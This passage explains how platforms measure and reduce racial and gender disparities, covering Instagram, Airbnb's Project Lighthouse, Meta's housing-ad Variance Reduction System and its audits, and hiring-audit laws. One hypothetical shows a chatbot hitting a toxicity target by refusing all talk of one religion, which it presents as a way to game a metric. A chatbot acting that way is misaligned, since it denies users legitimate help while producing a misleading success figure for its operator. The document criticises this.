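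The aggregate rate would have revealed little if Black users were a small share of the total, as group B is in the running example.

The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram’s Algorithm Banned Black Users* reports that the finding came from a test of proposed rules. Executives reportedly told the researchers to hide the result from colleagues and stop the work. Instagram then launched a modified version of the rules but did not let the researchers test it. The company said the researchers' original method was flawed.

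The measurement may have been flawed. A group label based on a user's activity is wrong for many people, and if the program and the label both react to the same slang, the label will exaggerate the disparity. A higher removal rate also doesn't show that the removals were mistaken. Reviewers would have had to read a sample of disabled accounts from each group to check. But these are reasons to improve the measurement rather than end it. Without testing the final rules, the researchers could not find out whether the changes had narrowed the gap.

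Facebook had also studied hate speech by race. Employees told NBC News (reposted by Elinfonet) that the company's policy treated attacks on all races alike and that, as a result, its automated tools caught far more hate aimed at white people than at Black people. The Washington Post later reported (carried by the Press Herald) that Facebook had not given the civil rights auditors it hired in 2018 the details of research showing that its algorithms disproportionately harmed minorities. In November 2021, the company said it would examine whether its platforms treat users differently by race (MPR News, *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently*, 2021).

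### Booking success on Airbnb

Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in 2020 to measure racial disparities among its US users. Its main metric is the booking success rate, the share of reservation requests that end in a confirmed booking. Airbnb groups guests by perceived race, based on their first names and profile photos. Perceived race suits this measurement better than self-reported race because a host who discriminates is reacting to what the profile suggests. According to Airbnb's *Fighting discrimination and making travel more open to all* (2024), the company analyses the data in aggregate and doesn't link perceived race to particular people or accounts.

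Fortune (2022) gives the first results, from a random sample of 750,000 requests made in 2021. The last column of the table is the remainder.

| Perceived race of guest | Successful requests | Unsuccessful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Latino | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| Asian | 93.4% | 6.6% |
| White | 94.1% | 5.9% |

Guests in every group succeeded more than 90% of the time, so the overall rate looked healthy. The gap in success rates between Black and white guests was 2.7 percentage points, far too large to be chance in a sample of this size. The ratio of the two rates was 0.97, well within 0.8 to 1.2, the example of an acceptable range in Red Hat's monitoring tool. But Black guests' requests failed about 1.5 times as often as white guests' did.

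The success rate doesn't show why requests fail. Some hosts may reject guests because of their race, while others may be wary of anyone without reviews, which would affect a group with more newcomers. One of Airbnb's remedies could help in both cases. Skift (2022) reported that the company made more guests eligible for Instant Book, which confirms a reservation without the host's approval. Guests no longer needed a review from an earlier host, but Airbnb had to verify their identity, and a record of breaking the rules could still exclude them. Airbnb had also changed when hosts see a guest's photo.

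Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* returned to the same metric. According to a Bloomberg article summarized in VRMA's *Airbnb's Quest to Tackle Racial Discrimination*, the gap between Black and white guests had halved, and Black guests' success rate had reached almost 95%, higher than white guests' rate in 2021. Airbnb reports that the rate rose for every perceived racial group, so the gap did not narrow at the expense of white guests.

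Far fewer Black guests were having requests fail, but their disadvantage relative to white guests had changed little. If Black guests succeeded about 95% of the time and the gap was about 1.35 points, roughly 5% of their requests failed, against 3.7% for white guests. Black guests' requests would still have failed nearly 1.4 times as often as white guests', compared with 1.5 times in 2021.

It is also hard to know how much the remedies contributed to the improvement. Airbnb credits them only "in part", and travel changed a lot after 2021 for other reasons. The metric leaves out people who gave up on the site before making a request, and it doesn't measure any burden on hosts who would have preferred to vet guests themselves.

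### Meta's housing ads

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta over housing ads on Facebook. It alleged, among other things, that the algorithms choosing who saw these ads relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. Meta settled within days. According to the Justice Department's web page on the case, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, then the legal maximum, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System. The two sides agreed on numerical targets in January 2023, and the Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

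The settlement compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any ad on Meta's platforms. The actual audience is the people who saw this ad. Meta counts impressions, meaning the number of times it shows an ad, and calculates each group's share of them in both audiences. It then computes:

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |share in eligible audience − share in actual audience|

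"Variance" here means roughly the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the breakdown of impressions to match that of the eligible audience. It differs from the statistical variance in earlier sections. If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men get 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 10%.

Meta uses the gender people have stated. It estimates race from surname and postcode using BISG, and assigns a person to a group if the estimated probability exceeds 50%. It doesn't keep estimated race in its user database, and it adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

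To reduce the variance, the system changes bids. Meta runs an auction each time it has space for an ad, and the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 2.00, an estimated chance of 0.03 and a quality score of 0.02. Its total value is 2.00 × 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.08, and it loses to a rival at 0.09. If men have seen too few of these ads, the VRS can raise the bid by 20% when showing the ad to a particular user would probably reduce the imbalance. The total becomes 0.092, and the ad wins. The software that adjusts the bid uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance figures, but doesn't receive the user's race or gender.

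### Did Meta meet its targets?

The targets apply to coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. The consultancy Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and the Justice Department approved, checked the results. The first row of the table comes from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), and the others come from the March and October 2024 editions. The rows cover ads with at least 300 impressions and a variance of 10% or less.

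| Period | Race: target | Race: result | Sex: target | Sex: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.6% | 87.6% |
| September–December 2023 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 90.2% | 93.8% |
| May–August 2024 | 80.1% | 83.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Meta met every target in these periods, including stricter ones with a 5% limit. Coverage by race rose by about eight percentage points, but in mid-2024 about one in six housing ads still exceeded the 10% limit.

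The checks also showed how much the measurement itself can affect the results. Guidehouse created artificial data and had Meta process it 30 times with privacy noise. The noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54% to 33%. One ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. The noise made Meta look worse in this test, so it doesn't explain why the company passed, but it makes the figure for any single ad unreliable.

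In late 2023, a software fault caused about a tenth of Meta's samples of the eligible audience to include fewer than three-quarters of the people requested. Guidehouse calculated that the fault could not have inflated coverage enough to account for Meta's passing result, although Meta had passed by only 1.2 points for race.

### Who paid for the smaller gap?

Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. It did not run its own ads or see what advertisers paid. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside by buying ads. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which turns on the VRS, and once undeclared. Because advertisers must declare real housing ads, the researchers used ads for other things, such as a hair product, golf and university courses. They drew their audiences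 from North Carolina's voter records, which list each voter's race and gender.

They ran 36 pairs, 18 to measure variance by race and 18 by gender. Without the VRS, the variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 cases. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases without the VRS.

These figures are somewhat circular. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible audience, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads with the VRS on, and those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The results for the hair product are more convincing. Its audience was 60% to 65% Black without the VRS, and 43% to 44% Black in all three repetitions with it.

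With the VRS on, the gap was smaller, but on average an ad reached 9.8% fewer people for the same budget and cost 12% more per 1,000 people reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, both groups saw the ad less often. This is called levelling down, which means making groups more equal by giving the better-served group less without giving the other group more. For example, if an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men, a platform can equalise the numbers by showing it to 200 fewer women without showing it to any more men.

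Each ad had a budget of only $20 and ran for one day, so the cost might differ for a large campaign. The cost also seems avoidable. When Imana and colleagues divided an ad's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost to advertisers.

In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta said it planned to extend the system beyond housing, and it did so for job and credit ads, where the settlement set no targets. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, 55% to 60% of its audience was Black, much closer to the result with the VRS off. Targets that a court can enforce seem to have made a difference, although this comparison used only one ad.

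As of November 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* recorded no early end to the oversight, which was due to expire in June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then.

### What an operator can change

Airbnb's Instant Book removed a human decision from some bookings, while Meta's VRS kept the existing decision process and adjusted its inputs. The operator of a chatbot or a moderation filter has several similar options.

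The operator can raise the threshold above which the filter blocks a message. Raising it for everyone reduces false alarms in both groups, but the filter then misses more abuse. Raising it only for group B narrows the gap more directly, but the filter would then treat identical messages differently depending on who wrote them, which many people would consider unfair and may be illegal in some settings.

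A new scorer that makes fewer mistakes in group B's dialect avoids this trade-off. The operator has to check it in every group, because the larger guard model described earlier was much better in English but no better in Hindi.

Changing the training data can help too. Dixon and colleagues reduced the disparity between identity terms with little effort by adding harmless passages, but most of it remained. Retraining for the best overall result is less reliable. In the surgical study, the pneumonia model's accuracy gap between Black and White patients remained after such retraining.

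Routing means sending some cases to a different model or to a person. Before blocking anything, an operator could send group B's flagged messages to reviewers who know the dialect. This costs money and delays replies, so it suits account suspensions better than live chat.

Appeals correct mistakes only for users who appeal. Suppose a moderation program wrongly disables 100 of 100,000 accounts in group A and 150 of 100,000 in group B. Of those owners, 60% in group A and 40% in group B appeal, and reviewers restore 80% of the accounts whose owners appeal.

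| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly disabled | 100 | 150 |
| Owners who appeal | 60 | 60 |
| Accounts restored | 48 | 48 |
| Still wrongly disabled | 52 | 102 |

Appeals help both groups, but the ratio between the groups rises from 1.5 to almost 2. People who have had bad experiences with a company may well be less willing to appeal, so the operator should track both removals and appeals by group.

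Some critics would change what the system optimises. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, suggests asking users which ads for housing, jobs and credit they want to see, instead of having the platform predict what is relevant to them. This could avoid choosing ads based on past behaviour, but many users might never answer.

### How a company can meet a target without helping anyone

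Imana and colleagues found several ways Meta could meet the terms of its settlement without giving more people access to housing ads. They did not show that Meta deliberately used any of these ways.

Under the settlement, variance is calculated from the number of impressions rather than the number of people who see an ad. If a platform shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each get 100 impressions. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women have seen the ad.

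Coverage also gives every ad above the minimum size equal weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers looked at about 33,000 political ads from 2024 with a total of 1.3 billion impressions, assuming that housing ads have a similar range of sizes. The target for race allowed 19% of larger ads to exceed the limit. Those ads would account for 19% of impressions if they were a random selection, but 79% if they were the largest ads. The researchers recommend counting people instead of impressions and setting separate targets for large and small ads.

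A chatbot operator could meet a toxicity target in a similarly unhelpful way. In the earlier example, group B's high toxic-reply rate came from the 27% of its conversations that were about a certain religion. If the chatbot politely refused to discuss that religion, B's toxic-reply rate would fall from 0.60% to about 0.06%, slightly below group A's. The dashboard would show success, but the chatbot would be refusing 13,500 of group B's conversations every month. An operator with a toxicity target should therefore also track refusals, answer quality and the number of active users in each group.

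### Why a company might prefer not to measure

A company that records a disparity creates evidence that others can use against it. In a US lawsuit, the other side can usually demand internal documents, and a chart showing that managers had known about a gap for a year could be very damaging. A company that never split its figures by group would have no such chart. This risk gives lawyers a reason to advise against measurement and managers a reason to keep the results within a small team. It isn't clear whether legal risk was the reason at Instagram, since the company blamed the method.

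A company that doesn't measure bias by group isn't fully protected, because outsiders can measure it too. Before the Meta settlement, journalists and academics had shown that the company's ad delivery was skewed, and the academics did it by buying pairs of ads, as any advertiser could. Outsiders can also run counterfactual replays on a chatbot, but they can't see real users' conversations or what the chatbot has stored from earlier ones.

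An outside auditor with access to internal data could find more. Guidehouse's work for Meta is a partial example, but Meta paid the firm and supplied the totals it checked. Imana and colleagues suggest strengthening such reviews with test ads, which don't depend on the company's own figures. For a chatbot, the auditor could draw its own sample from the logs, apply its own scorer and run its own replays.

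Another reply is to protect companies that test themselves, as US fair-lending law already does in a limited way. If a lender voluntarily tests its own compliance, for instance by sending people to pose as applicants, and corrects any likely violation, the results are generally privileged, so opponents can't obtain them for use in court. The privilege covers only tests that produce new information, not an analysis of the lender's existing loan files. A similar rule for chatbots would protect counterfactual replay but not observational monitoring, which is the method that covers what users actually experienced.

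The main objection to such a privilege is that it would let a company keep a serious harm secret. Requiring the company to fix the problem reduces this risk, but users and regulators still have to trust that it did. California takes a different approach for employers. Under rules in force since October 2025, a court or agency can consider whether an employer tested its automated hiring tools for bias, how good the tests were and how the employer responded to the results. This gives employers a reason to test without hiding what they find, although ignoring a bad result would count against them.

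### Which rules require audits or monitoring by group?

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to directly requiring measurement by group. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion in the city must have had the tools independently audited for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. The law sets no minimum ratio, and *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the audits cover only race and gender. An annual audit could also miss a disparity that lasts for a few months.

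Few employers seem to publish the audits. *Null Compliance* describes a search of 391 employers' websites that found only 18 audit reports. The law gives employers wide discretion to decide whether their tool is covered, and outsiders can't check that decision, so a missing report doesn't necessarily mean an employer broke the law.

The city agency responsible for the law also did not look hard for violations. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". Its criticisms included inconsistent handling of complaints and little effort to find unreported violations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State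 Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The agency promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider's instructions must also describe, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. Neither rule explicitly requires the provider to track metrics by group, but without doing so, it would be hard to show that a hiring tool remains free of serious bias. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. These duties wouldn't apply to an ordinary chatbot, which isn't a high-risk system.

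State laws in the US mostly prohibit discriminatory results without specifying how to look for them. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on applicants or workers, but it doesn't require an audit. California's rules encourage testing in the way described above, and they require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. An employer can break either state's rules without intending to discriminate, so it needs some way to find out whether its tools produce discriminatory results.

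The federal government has retreated from enforcing disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give enforcement of the doctrine low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact cases, because Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, the Supreme Court accepted it for housing in 2015, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. But the federal government is now less likely to bring another case like the one against Meta, and without such a settlement, no court would set targets for a platform's ads or appoint someone to check them.
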